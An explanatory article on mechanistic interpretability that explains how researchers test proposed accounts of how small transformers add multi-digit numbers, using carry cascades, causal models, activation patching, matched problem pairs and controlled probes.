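# Testing a proposed explanation of how a small neural network does arithmetic

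## What does an account of an arithmetic network claim?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what a trained neural network computes between its input and its output. Much of the work uses very small networks trained on a single task, such as adding two five-digit numbers. Training adjusts a network's numerical weights until its answers are right, but it doesn't produce a description of the network's method, so researchers have to propose one. For example, they might propose that one part adds the two digits in each column, another works out the carry, and a later part combines the two. Such a proposal is an *account* of the network. It specifies which values the network computes, where and from what it computes them, and how they produce the answer.

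A plausible account can still be wrong. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), a philosophical treatment of the field, sets four conditions for a valid account. The account must concern the network itself (and not, say, the procedure that samples its outputs), refer to things that exist inside the network, trace a step-by-step causal chain, and yield predictions that a test could contradict. To meet the last two conditions, an account of an addition network must name the steps between the digits and the answer, and predict what the network would answer if one of those steps came out differently.

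### A small transformer that adds

The networks are mostly transformers, like today's language models but far smaller. Those in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) have two or three layers, with three or four attention heads per layer, and about 10 million parameters. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, has 96 layers.

Such a network takes a problem as a row of tokens. Here each digit or sign is one token, so "54321+77779=" has twelve. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each token position then has its own running vector, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the residual stream as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer uses this vector to compute an output, then adds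 that output to the vector, so a value that one layer has added stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. The numbers the network computes internally while processing a problem are its activations.

Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers do the computing. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it takes a weighted average of information from that position and earlier ones, then adds the result to the residual stream there. An MLP layer works on each position separately, passing the vector there through a set of simple units called neurons and adding the result back at the same position. The heads are therefore the only parts that carry information from one token to another. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) builds its analysis of a one-layer network on this point. Because the two digits of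 a column sit at different positions, any account in which an MLP layer computes the carry must also specify which heads brought the digits there.

After the last layer, the network converts the residual stream at each position into a score for every possible next token, so it predicts each answer digit from the position just before it. If the answer starts directly after the "=", the network has to predict the most significant digit at the "=", one token after the last digit of the problem.

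### Column addition and its three kinds of column

Number the columns from the right, starting at 0 for the units, and write $a_i$ and $b_i$ for the two digits in column $i$. Let $c_i$ be the carry-in, the carry that column $i$ receives from its right-hand neighbour, with $c_0 = 0$. Then the digit sum, the answer digit and the next carry are

$$s_i = a_i + b_i$$

$$d_i = (s_i + c_i) \bmod 10$$

$$c_{i+1} = 1 \text{ if } s_i + c_i \ge 10, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

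"Mod 10" means the remainder after division by 10, which here is the last digit. Since $s_i + c_i$ is at most 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, the carry is always 0 or 1.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) use the example 147 + 255 in *The Lookahead Limitation*. In the units, 7 + 5 = 12, so the digit in column 0 is 2 and 1 is carried. In the tens, 4 + 5 = 9, which the carry raises to 10, so the digit in column 1 is 0 and 1 is carried again. In the hundreds, 1 + 2 = 3, which the carry raises to 4, so the answer is 402.

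What a column does with a carry depends only on its digit sum:

| Digit sum | Carry-out if no carry arrives | Carry-out if a carry arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or less | 0 | 0 |
| exactly 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 or more | 1 | 1 |

A column whose digits sum to 10 or more always produces a carry, regardless of the columns to its right. A column that sums to 8 or less never produces one, even if it receives a carry. A column that sums to 9 produces a carry only if it receives one. A cascade is a carry that passes through one or more columns that sum to 9. In 147 + 255, for example, the carry from the ones column passes through the tens column to the hundreds. Of the 100 possible digit pairs, 45 sum to 10 or more, 45 sum to 8 or less, and only 10 sum to 9, which makes long cascades rare in random problems.

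Quirke and colleagues turned this sorting into a value for each column, which is 1 if the column makes a carry, 0 if it stops one, and U, for uncertain, if its digits sum to 9. (In the units column a 9 counts as 0, because no carry can arrive there.) The combined value of two neighbouring columns is the left column's value, unless that is U, in which case it is the right column's. Repeating this rule down to the units always removes the U. For 147 + 255, the tens column is U and the units column is 1, so the carry into the hundreds is 1.

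### Why the highest digit is the hard one

Compare 147 + 255 = 402 with 147 + 251 = 398. The problems agree in every token except the very last digit, yet the answers differ in the first. A network that writes the hundreds digit first cannot put it down as a 3 or a 4 until it has, in some form, followed the effect of the units through the tens. On paper one would start at the right and have the carry ready on reaching the hundreds. The network has to settle the cascade internally, before it has written a single digit that it could consult. (Strictly, this applies to the carry into the highest column. The carries further down could wait until their own digits are due.)

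*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) states two lemmas about the order in which the digits of a sum are output. Any procedure that outputs the highest digit first needs access to all digits of both numbers from its first output on. If the lowest digit comes first, a procedure can compute each digit from only the two digits in that column and one carry. In training on three-digit addition, a network of about 10.6 million parameters levelled off at slightly over 85% correct with 10,000 examples when answers were written highest digit first. With the answers reversed, it learned the task perfectly from around 2,500 examples.

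A network that writes the highest digit first may still fail to resolve some cascades. The one-layer network of Quirke and Barez did well on problems like 45 + 55 = 100, where the carry crosses one column, but badly on problems like 445 + 555 = 1000, where it crosses two. The later two-layer networks of Quirke and colleagues, trained on many more cascades, handle much longer ones.

### Three claims of rising strength

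The weakest claim one can make about such a network is that it behaves as if it adds. The evidence is a high score on new problems, which reveals little about the method. Baeumel and colleagues tested two general language models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write numbers one digit at a time. The models got the first digit of a two-number sum right in roughly 95 to 98% of cases. A shortcut that estimates the carry from the digit sum of the next column alone, and guesses when that sum is 9, would do about as well. The researchers put its expected score at 97.4%, treating all nineteen possible digit sums as equally likely. Weighting the sums by how many digit pairs produce each gives about 95%, still close to the observed scores. The errors were more informative, because both models did poorly on problems with a digit sum of 9 in the tens column, whether or not a carry arrived there, and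 did well on the rest. On overall accuracy alone, they would have been mistaken for networks that resolve cascades.

Right answers do not show that a network uses the schoolbook method either. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that transformers trained to add four numbers learned the highest digit first and the units last, even when the researchers reversed the order of the answer digits or of the input digits. One might have expected the opposite, because in the schoolbook method each column needs the carry from the column to its right. The order in which a network learns digits need not be the order in which it computes them, so this finding doesn't show which method the transformers use, but it is a reason not to infer the schoolbook method from a good score.

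A stronger claim is that the network computes certain intermediate values, such as the carry into each column. Evidence for this has to come from the activations. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, studied a small transformer that multiplies four-digit numbers. Its columns follow the same formulas as above, except that the digit sum becomes a sum of products and the carry can reach 30. They found that the activations at the position before an answer digit lie roughly on a ring, ordered by the size of the carry-in. They called this a correlation. A value can be readable from the activations without influencing what the network writes, so they ran a separate experiment to test whether the later layers use it.

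The strongest claim is that these values sit in named parts and cause the answer. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, makes one for two-layer networks that add three-digit numbers. On his account, the first layer adds the digits of each column and separates the sums of 10 or more from the rest, the attention heads of the second layer work out which columns receive a carry, and the final MLP layer adds it. (His main networks produce all the answer digits at once, so the problem of writing the highest digit first does not arise for them.)

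Quirke and Barez are just as specific about their one-layer network. For a middle digit of the answer, such as the one in column 3, one head computes the sum of that column without its carry. A second head computes whether column 2 makes a carry, sums to 9 or does neither, and a third computes whether column 1 makes a carry. The MLP layer then looks up the answer digit in what amounts to a memorised table of 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 entries. The scheme doesn't use column 0 for this digit, which fits the network's trouble with 445 + 555. They checked the roles of the heads by removing them one at a time, but said they had not proven the table by experiment.

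A good score on a test of the account is also not enough to support a claim about causes. *Position* (2026), a critique of causal language in the field, argues that researchers often report such scores without stating the assumptions under which their experiment would identify a cause, and that wrong attributions have sometimes received high scores. An answer key is enough to test the claim about behaviour. The experiments described from here on test the claims about intermediate values and causes.

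### Why arithmetic suits such tests

A few lines of code can compute the answer to any addition problem, along with the digit sum, the carry and any other value an account might mention, in every column. A researcher can therefore label each activation with the value it supposedly holds and check whether it does. Most tasks that interest people don't allow this, because nobody knows what the intermediate steps should be.

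Problems are also practically unlimited. There are 10 billion ways to pair two five-digit numbers (counting those with leading zeros), and Quirke and Barez trained their network on 1.8 million of them, less than 0.02%, so stored answers can't explain its success on the rest. Experimenters can also write as many examples as they need of rare cases, such as the longest cascades, which according to Quirke and colleagues occur in only about 3 of every 10,000 random ten-digit problems.

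None of this shows which algorithm the network has learned. An algorithm can find the carry into the highest column by working from the right, or by working from the left and leaving each U open until a column further right resolves it. Electronic adders can use a third method. *A logarithmic-depth quantum carry-lookahead adder* describes the classical circuit, which sorts binary columns into the same three kinds and then merges them into ever larger blocks, so the number of steps grows far more slowly than the number of columns. All three methods produce the same answers and the same carries. Quirke and colleagues, who compared 46 trained networks, therefore accept that a network may use a valid algorithm other than the one a researcher would write down. Knowing the correct value of the carry also doesn't establish that the network represents a carry at all.

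Probes and ablation can help test such an account. A *probe* is a simple classifier or regression trained to read a chosen value, such as the carry, from the network's activations. *Ablation* removes a part's contribution by replacing its output with zero, with an average over many problems, or with its output on a random problem. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists these variants among others.

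*Activation patching* replaces an activation in the run of one problem, the receiving problem, with the same activation from the run of another, the donor problem. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, describes three runs, one for each unchanged input and a third with the replacement in place. The technique is also called interchange intervention or causal tracing (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). An account might locate the carry into the hundreds in one particular activation. To test this, a researcher can copy that activation from the run of 147 + 251, where the carry is 0, into the run of 147 + 255, where the carry is 1. If the account is right and no other part of the network supplies the same carry, the first digit of the answer should change from 4 to 3.

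## How does an account become predictions that can fail?

The claim that a network "computes the carry and passes it on" is hard to prove wrong, because it leaves out which digits the carry comes from, which part holds it and which uses it. Researchers fill these gaps by writing the account as a causal model, a list of variables with a function that computes each one from the others. They then name the part and position that hold each variable, and the connections that transmit it.

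### Writing the account as a causal model

In an example adapted from *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), a network adds three numbers X, Y and Z. On the proposed account, it first computes P = X + Y and then adds Z. For 4, 2 and 8, P is 6 and the answer is 14. For 2, 9 and 7, P is 11 and the answer is 18. Suppose a researcher copies the activation that supposedly holds P from the run on 2, 9 and 7 into the run on 4, 2 and 8. The account predicts an output of 11 + 8 = 19, which is not the answer to either problem. If the network instead added Y and Z first and held their sum in that activation, the output would be 4 + 16 = 20. If the activation held the whole answer, the output would be 18, and if no later part of the network used it, the output would stay at 14.

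*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) treats the network as a causal model too, so the test is to make the same replacement in both models and check whether their outputs agree. The share of problem pairs on which they agree is the *interchange accuracy*.

Accounts of real networks have more entries. Quirke and colleagues describe a five-digit adder in twenty lines, each giving a value, its formula and the parts that compute it. According to one line, a single head and MLP layer compute the value for column 2, which is 0, 1 or U, at the position of the second number's hundreds digit. An account can also be wrong about the order of the parts. A part that merges the values of columns 1 and 0 has to come after the parts that compute them. The researchers' six-digit network has more than 30 such constraints, which a program checks.

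The table below is an illustration for a three-digit adder, combining two published accounts. The role of each layer and the layout come from Kruthoff. In this layout, sums stay below 1000, and the problem ends in three "=" tokens, where the network writes the hundreds, tens and units at the same time. The rule for columns that sum to 9 and the carry state $t_i$, which can be 0, 1 or U, come from Quirke and colleagues.

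| Value | Function | Held by | Goes to | A prediction that could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sum $s_i$ | $a_i + b_i$ | First-layer heads, at the second number's digit in column $i$ | First MLP layer; second-layer heads | Reading: a probe recovers $s_i$ there, and its reading doesn't move when digits in other columns change |
| Carry state $t_i$ | 0 if $s_i \le 8$, U if 9, 1 if $\ge 10$ (a 9 in the units counts as 0) | First MLP layer, same position | Second-layer heads at the answer positions further left | Transplanting: the tens state of 147 + 235, copied into 147 + 255, changes 402 to 302 |
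| Carry-in $c_i$ | $c_1 = t_0$; $c_2 = t_1$, or $t_0$ if $t_1$ is U | Second-layer heads, at the "=" where digit $i$ appears | Final MLP layer, same position | Transplanting: the hundreds carry-in of 147 + 251, copied into 147 + 255, changes 402 to 302 |
| Answer digit $d_i$ | $(s_i + c_i) \bmod 10$ | Final MLP layer, which adds the carry to the digit already there | Output | Removing: columns that receive a carry come out one too low and the rest stay right, so 147 + 255 gives 392 |

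The proposed connections between parts of the network also yield predictions. On this account, the heads that write the hundreds carry read the state of the units column, but that state affects the carry only when the tens digits sum to 9. A researcher can overwrite the information passed along that one connection with the state from a problem that has no units carry. The answer to 147 + 255 should then drop from 402 to 302, while 147 + 265 should still give 412, because its tens digits produce a carry on their own.

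Each row needs its own experiment. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) points out that interchange accuracy depends only on the causal model's output after the replacement, not on the steps that produced it. For a carry, the paper reduces the prediction to a choice between two sums, one with the carry and one without. Interchange accuracy on the carry-in row can therefore be high even when the digit-sum row has a wrong entry, as long as the predicted outputs are the same.

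### When a correct prediction means little

*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) recommends what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severe tests, which a hypothesis would very probably fail if it were wrong. The paper suggests that researchers ask how likely their method is to show that a mechanism is absent when it is absent. One way to find out is to run the method on a system whose design is already known.

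They also say a prediction should differ both from what one would expect of a reasonable baseline, at a minimum an untrained network, and from what any other plausible mechanism would produce.

By this standard, the digit-sum row of the table is a weak test. Almost any method that works column by column needs the digit sum, so a probe that recovers it is only weak evidence for one such method over another. The transplants are harder to pass, because a network that ignores the units when it writes the hundreds would keep the same hundreds digit when the donor problem differs only in the units.

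*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in a translation model. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that responds to doctors then also responds to men, and no example from those data can show which of the two it represents. Finding out requires a sentence about a female doctor or a man who is not a doctor.

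Quirke and colleagues encountered a case like this in their five-digit adder. They could not tell whether the carry value computed at one position has two states or three, and they note that their account would work with either after small alterations. The three-state entry may be right, but none of their measurements there support it over a two-state one. They did settle a similar question. Before the network writes the hundreds digit, it needs the carry into that column, which it has already computed four positions earlier. It could reuse that value or compute it again, and the answers would be the same. Activation patching showed that it computes the carry again and uses the earlier value only where the two disagree.

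### One problem, three answers

Take 445 + 555, for a network that writes four answer digits. The digit sums are 10 in the units, 9 in the tens and 9 in the hundreds. Consider three rules that the network might follow to decide whether a column receives a carry:

- The *neighbour rule* adds a carry if the column to the right sums to at least 10.
- The *single-9 rule* also adds one if the column to the right sums to 9 and the column beyond that sums to at least 10.
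- The *full rule* follows a cascade through any number of 9s.

All three rules give 0 for the units digit and, because the tens column receives a carry, 0 for the tens digit. They differ in the hundreds and thousands. The neighbour rule adds no carry to the hundreds because the tens column sums to 9, so it gives 9 there. The hundreds column also sums to 9, so the rule gives 0 in the thousands and its answer is 0900. The single-9 rule also takes into account that the units column sums to 10, so it correctly gives 0 in the hundreds. It can't carry past two 9s, so it gives 0 in the thousands and its answer is 0000. The full rule gives the correct answer, 1000.

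A wrong answer can therefore identify the rule behind it. The one-layer network of Quirke and Barez fails on cascades, but the published evidence conflicts on which rule it follows. Their pseudocode amounts to the single-9 rule, which gives 0001 for 555 + 446. Quirke and colleagues later reported the network's answer as 0901, the answer the neighbour rule gives.

The range of problems limits which rules a test can tell apart. Kruthoff's three-digit sums stay below 1000, so a carry can cross at most one 9, in the tens. The single-9 rule and the full rule therefore give the same answer to every problem, and no test within that range can check whether an account of his network is right to specify one rather than the other.

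### Rivals that don't work in columns

A network might also rely on patterns it has memorised, such as particular digits that occurred together in training. On a column-based account, 445 + 555 and 362 + 638 are the same kind of problem because both have digit sums of 10, 9 and 9 from right to left, so the network should get both right or make the same error on both. If it relies on memorised patterns, its success should depend on which digits it has seen together, and swapping the two numbers might change the answer.

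Another possibility is that the network estimates how large the answer is. Quirke and colleagues cite a 2025 study which found that Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku combines lookup tables with estimates of magnitude. For 445 + 555, such a network might look up that the last digit is 0 and estimate that the sum is close to 1000. If it made a mistake, one would expect 990 or 1010, while 0000 would be very surprising.

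Poor results on cascades don't by themselves rule out this kind of estimation. When a carry crosses a 9 in the tens and a 9 in the hundreds, the three lower columns add up to 990 plus a number from 10 to 18, so their sum is always between 1000 and 1008. Because this is just above a round number, a slightly low estimate would also make the first digit wrong. To separate the two explanations, one can keep the answer fixed and change the number of 9s the carry has to cross. All three problems in this table have the answer 1005.

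| Method | 505 + 500 (no 9 to cross) | 465 + 540 (one 9) | 448 + 557 (two 9s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour rule | 1005 | 0005 | 0905 |
| Single-9 rule | 1005 | 1005 | 0005 |
| Full rule | 1005 | 1005 | 1005 |
| Estimate of size | equally error-prone on all three | equally error-prone on all three | equally error-prone on all three |

(The last row assumes that the estimate depends only on the size of the sum. An estimate that was better for round numbers like 500 would break the tie, so a real test would need many problems of each type with varied digits.)

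### Why random problems are weak tests

Let $p_i$ be the chance that column $i$ of a random problem receives a carry. Since 45 of the 100 digit pairs always make a carry and another 10, those that sum to 9, pass one on,

$$p_{i+1} = 0.45 + 0.10\,p_i, \qquad p_0 = 0$$

This gives 0.45 for the tens column, 0.495 for the hundreds and 0.4995 for the thousands, and the values approach 0.5.

Now suppose that one predicts the carry-out of a column above the units from its own two digits, and predicts no carry for a 9. The prediction fails only if the column sums to 9 and a carry arrives, which happens with probability of about 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05. The local pair alone is therefore right about 95% of the time. With the column to the right taken into account as well, the prediction fails only if both columns sum to 9 and a carry arrives, with a probability of about 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. That is 99.5%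 correct. In general, $k$ columns in a row all sum to 9 with probability $10^{-k}$, and a prediction that uses $k$ columns is right with probability

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 10^{-k}$$

(slightly more in the lowest columns, where a carry is less likely to arrive).

These figures are for one column. A five-digit problem has four places where the neighbour rule can fail, so the rule would get about 17% of random problems wrong, too many to be mistaken for correct addition. The single-9 rule would get just over 1% wrong, which could easily be mistaken for imperfect training. A wrong account of the internals is harder to detect, because its predictions usually concern one value in one column, where the error rate is lower. For example, a probe might read "the carry into column 3" with 95% accuracy from an activation that holds only whether column 2 sums to at least 10.

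Adding more random problems is a slow way to test rare cases. A carry crosses three given columns in about 1 of 2,000 problems, so most tests of 1,000 random problems will not include one.

A random split between training and test problems has a similar weakness. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (OOD means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data), set aside a random 20% of all 10,000 two-digit additions and built a lookup table from the other 80%. Each entry gives the resulting digit and carry-out for one combination of two digits and a carry-in, and there are only 200 such entries. The table got every held-out problem right. It got none right on a split that held out chains of carries. It also got none right at first on a split that held out certain pairs of units digits, but reached 85% once 3 + 8 could be looked up as 8 + 3. A network's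 perfect score on the random split would be little evidence about its method, because a table of single columns gets the same score.

### Building cascade sets

Since cascades rarely turn up by chance, researchers have to write them. A cascade that crosses $k$ columns takes four choices:

1. For the column where the carry starts, pick one of the 45 pairs that sum to at least 10.
2. For each of the next $k$ columns to the left, pick any of the ten pairs that sum to 9.
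3. For the column after those, pick a pair that sums to 8 or less, so the carry stops there.
4. Fill the remaining columns at random.

For $k = 2$ this might give 31628 + 24375 = 56003. The neighbour rule would give 55903 and the single-9 rule 55003. Using all ten digit pairs that sum to 9 keeps the set from relying on a single pair, such as 4 + 5, which a network could have memorised.

Every cascade also needs a matching problem in which the same columns sum to 9 but no carry reaches them, such as 31620 + 24373 = 55993. Without these matching problems, a network that always treats a 9 as a carry would get every answer right. Baeumel and colleagues used similar sets to test two language models they suspected of looking only one column ahead. The tens digits sum to 9 in both sets. In one set of 100 problems, a carry arrives from the units, as in 246 + 155 = 401, and in the other, no carry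 arrives, as in 256 + 142 = 398. The full rule gets the hundreds digit right in both sets, while the neighbour rule gets it right only when no carry arrives. A network that guesses whenever it meets a 9 gets about half of each set right. The models did poorly on both sets, which counts against both rules and is consistent with guessing.

The researchers also made ordinary random problems more informative by having the models add more numbers. With four numbers, the carry into a column can be as large as 3, so the carry out is uncertain when the column's digits sum to a number ending in 7, 8 or 9. They calculated that the one-column shortcut should then get 88% of first digits right. (Weighting each sum by how often it occurs gives 85%, because exactly three sums in ten end in 7, 8 or 9.) They report that both models' accuracy fell as the shortcut predicts. This is a stronger result than the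 match on two numbers, because the shortcut predicted a decline across new tasks with nothing left to adjust.

Quirke and colleagues instead raised the frequency of known hard cases in 60% of their *training* data, partly by changing random digits of one number so that the chosen columns summed to 9. This makes sums of 9 common but leaves it to chance whether a carry reaches them, so a test set also needs to fix the digits in the column where the carry starts. Researchers should also report scores separately for each cascade length, because an overall average depends on how many examples of each length they included.

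Very small tasks don't need sampling. *PLOT* (2026) studies a recurrent network (one that reads its input step by step) that adds two four-bit binary numbers. There are only 256 problems, so all of them can serve as receiving problems. The donor problems include 18 chosen to change particular carries: three for the first carry, five for the second, seven for the third and three for the last.

### Building matched pairs

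For a transplant, the choice of donor matters as much as the choice of receiving problem. In a *matched pair*, the two problems differ in the value under test and agree in the other values that could affect the answer. For testing the carry into the hundreds, 147 + 255 and 147 + 251 are a good first try. Only one digit differs between the problems, and in both the hundreds digits sum to 3 and the tens digits to 9. But the units digit of the answer also differs (2 against 8). Choosing units sums exactly 10 apart removes this difference, as in 147 + 255 = 402 and 140 + 252 = 392.

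A matched pair of inputs can't differ only in the carry into the hundreds, because that carry depends only on the sum of the tens digits and the carry out of the units. At least one of those must also change, so a single pair can't rule out that the activation holds that value instead of the carry. The solution is to use several pairs that produce the same carry from different combinations of tens sum and units carry.

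| Receiving problem ← donor problem | What differs upstream | Hundreds digit if the activation holds the carry into the hundreds | If it holds only whether the tens sum to at least 10 | If it holds only the carry out of the units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 147 + 255 ← 147 + 251 | units carry | 4 becomes 3 | stays 4 | 4 becomes 3 |
| 147 + 265 ← 147 + 225 | tens sum | 4 becomes 3 | 4 becomes 3 | stays 4 |
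| 147 + 255 ← 141 + 262 | both, but the carry into the hundreds is 1 in each | stays 4 | stays 4 | 4 becomes 3 |

The first two rows of this table together separate all three possibilities, which no single row does. The last row is a control. Its donor has different digits and different upstream values, yet the account predicts that the hundreds digit won't change. If it does change, the transplant is doing something other than delivering that carry. Quirke and colleagues ran similar controls, with donors whose deciding carry belonged to the same class as the receiving problem's.

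Deliberately mismatched pairs can be useful too, provided each possible content of the activation leads to a different answer. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that compares interpretability methods, illustrates its carry test with 17 + 25 = 42 as the receiving problem and 30 + 47 = 77 as the donor. If the transplant moves only the carry, the answer becomes 32. Moving the units sum gives 37, moving the tens sum gives 82, and moving the whole answer gives 77. A pair like this shows what the activation contained even when the account is wrong, whereas a closely matched pair often shows only whether the expected change happened.

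The benchmark's designers warn that naive ways of sampling pairs can leave out crucial cases. Their procedure drops every pair in which the network gets either problem wrong before any transplant. This is sensible, since it is unclear what a transplant should do to a run that was already wrong. But if the network has trouble with cascades, the filter removes mostly cascades, and the neighbour rule and the full rule may agree on the pairs that remain. It is therefore worth counting how many pairs of each type remain.

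The right set of test problems depends on the claim. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tests whether language models use separate groups of neurons for the hundreds, tens and units. Its main experiments use 200 pairs of problems per set, with one number shared between the two problems and no carry in any column. This design is reasonable because a carry would let one column affect another. Pairs without carries can't test an account of carries, which the researchers examine separately.

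### Is the hundreds position a digit or a carry flag?

Shintani's study applies this way of thinking to very small GPT-style transformers. The ones in this experiment have one layer, four heads and a width of 16, so the residual stream at each position is just 16 numbers. They learn from all 10,000 two-digit additions, written with leading zeros, as in 49+07=056.

In those problems the hundreds digit of the answer is always 0 or 1, and it is 1 exactly when the tens column sends a carry. A network could have learned to treat that position as a proper digit, worked out from the hundreds column plus a carry, or as a flag that records whether a carry arrived. Both accounts fit every training problem, but they give different predictions for three-digit numbers. For 289 + 173 = 462, the correct digit is 4 and the flag is 1. For 241 + 320 = 561, the digit is 5 and the flag is 0.

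Shintani first had to make sure the network could process the longer format. A standard version got 92% of two-digit problems right, but only 0.08% when the same sums had extra zeros in front, as in 049+007=0056. Its failure on three-digit numbers would not have been evidence about carries, because the format alone could have caused it. He therefore also trained on the small sums in the longer format.

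He then compared three groups of networks, each with five random starting points. The first group had no further training. The second was trained further on duplicates of problems it had already learned. The third received the same amount of extra training on examples that contradict the flag account. The test problems fell into three sets: no carry into the hundreds, a carry into the hundreds, and a carry into the thousands. He measured the share of fully correct answers and a margin, the network's score for the flag digit minus its score for the true digit, so a positive margin means the flag digit scored higher.

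| Networks | Correct answers (no carry / into hundreds / into thousands) | Margin on the corresponding sets |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.00% / 0.00% / 0.72% | +288.0 / +98.9 / +238.8 |
| Duplicates | 0.00% / 0.02% / 1.16% | +335.9 / +101.7 / +271.5 |
| Targeted examples | 3.32% / 4.50% / 2.50% | −109.9 / −105.2 / −30.1 |

After training on the targeted examples, the margins changed sign on all three sets, and the share of answers with the top two digits correct rose from almost nothing to 69% where no carry enters the hundreds. Accuracy hardly improved, and the remaining errors were mostly in the lower digits. The duplicates left the margins positive, so the amount of extra training can't explain the reversal.

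The result counts clearly against the digit account for the untreated networks, but it is weaker evidence that the position is a *carry* flag. The margin compares the flag digit with the true digit, for example 1 with 4, and never compares 0 with 1. A network that had only learned not to write anything above 1 in that position would also have a positive margin. One could test for this with pairs of three-digit problems that differ only in whether a carry arrives at that position, checking whether the network scores 1 above 0 with the carry and 0 above 1 without it.

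Shintani notes that the evidence consists of answers, scores and attention patterns, and doesn't include a full account of the circuit in the weights. He didn't remove or transplant the supposed flag, and he ran this comparison only on the one-layer networks. Later experiments in the series used networks that were still tiny, with two layers and a width of 32. After further training, the tens digit in those networks' answers tended to be too low when the tens column produced no carry and too high when it produced one. He could see this pattern only because he had sorted the problems by carry.

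## Can the carry be read from the activations, and is it then used?

A probe is the easiest way to check whether a carry is where it should be under a proposed explanation. It doesn't show that any later part of the network uses the carry, which is the other half of the claim.

### Fitting a carry probe

Take the illustrative three-digit adder from the previous section, in which the second-layer heads deliver the carry into the hundreds to the first "=". Probing for that carry takes four steps:

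1. Choose the layer and position that the account names. Here this is the residual stream at the first "=", after the second layer's heads and before its MLP layer.
2. Run the network on several thousand problems. For each one, save the vector $h$ at that point and label it with the true carry $c_2$.
3. Fit a logistic regression to most of these problems. It looks for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that bring the following value close to 1 when there is a carry and close to 0 when there is none:

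$$P(c_2 = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

4. Test it on the remaining problems, counting any value above 0.5 as a carry.

The carry into the hundreds depends only on the tens and units digits, so 147 + 255 and 347 + 155 have the same carry for the same reason. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the probe has effectively been trained on the test problem. Problems that share those four digits should be kept in the same set.

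A probe's accuracy on its training problems means very little. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) fitted carry probes to Olmo-3-7B, a language model whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, using at most 192 training problems per probe. With more dimensions than problems, a linear probe can almost always separate any set of labels perfectly, including random ones. Dalton fixed the probe settings in advance and reported results for all 32 layers. Picking the best layer on the test set would have made the result look better than it is.

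Also, 50% is not always the right baseline for a carry. Suppose a probe is trained to predict the carry out of the units at a position where the network has received only one of the two units digits. The network can't have computed the carry yet, but a 9 produces a carry nine times out of ten and a 0 never does, so the best guess from that one digit is right 75% of the time.

### Controls and what they exclude

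A high test score has several possible explanations besides the one the researcher hopes for. Each of these controls deals with one of them.

| Control | Explanation it excludes, if the real probe does clearly better |
|---|---|
| The same probe on an untrained copy of the network | The architecture and the tokens make the carry readable without any learning |
| The same probe on the input digits alone | The probe works out the carry itself |
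| The same probe trained on random labels | The probe is flexible enough to memorise any labelling |
| A test on cascades only | The activation holds only whether the neighbouring column sums to 10 or more |

The second control matters more than one might expect, because a linear probe can do this piece of arithmetic. The carry into the hundreds is 1 exactly when

$$10\,(a_1 + b_1) + (a_0 + b_0) \ge 100$$

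and a weighted sum with a threshold is all that logistic regression computes. For 147 + 255 the left side is 102, and for 147 + 251 it is 98. If all four digits are readable at the "=", a probe could in principle get every carry right there, even though the network has done nothing except copy the digits. In practice this is hard to learn from limited data, because the units digits need only a tenth of the weight of the tens digits and matter only when the tens sum to 9. The digits-only control measures how far the probe gets with it.

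Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, addressed the same worry differently. They tested Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer language model, on three-digit additions, half of which it answered with the wrong first digit. Probes in the late layers found the *correct* first digit with over 90% accuracy. To check whether the probes were doing the addition, the researchers probed layer 5 for the digits of the two numbers. Those digits were readable with 88% to 100% accuracy, so a probe that could add would have found the answer there, but the correct answer became readable only much later. They concluded that the late layers probably hold partial, noisy information about the result, which the probe refines.

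Hewitt and Liang proposed testing probes on random labels, which they call control tasks, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Each label has to be attached to something that recurs, because if every problem got a new random label, any probe would score about 50% on the test set. For a carry, one could assign a random 0 or 1 to each of the 100 digit pairs in the tens column and keep it fixed across training and test problems. If a probe predicts these labels as well as it predicts the carry, it is flexible enough to learn any table of digit pairs, so its score on the carry is weak evidence that the network computes the carry.

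Cascades are the most direct test of what the activation contains. On random problems, the neighbouring column's digits alone predict the carry about 95% of the time. A probe that scores 97% on these problems could be right every time that column doesn't sum to 9, but only 70% of the time when it does. On an equal mix of cascades and their matching problems, the neighbouring column's digits predict the carry no better than chance. The training set also needs plenty of both kinds of problem. If it has few, the probe may learn to use the neighbouring column's digits, which fit the training data nearly as well as the true carry, even when the activation also contains the true carry.

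### When the answer digit gives the carry away

A column's digit sum and answer digit together determine whether there was a carry into it. If the digits of a column sum to 3 and the network is about to write a 4, there must have been a carry into that column. A probe with access to both values can therefore recover the carry even if the network never represented it separately.

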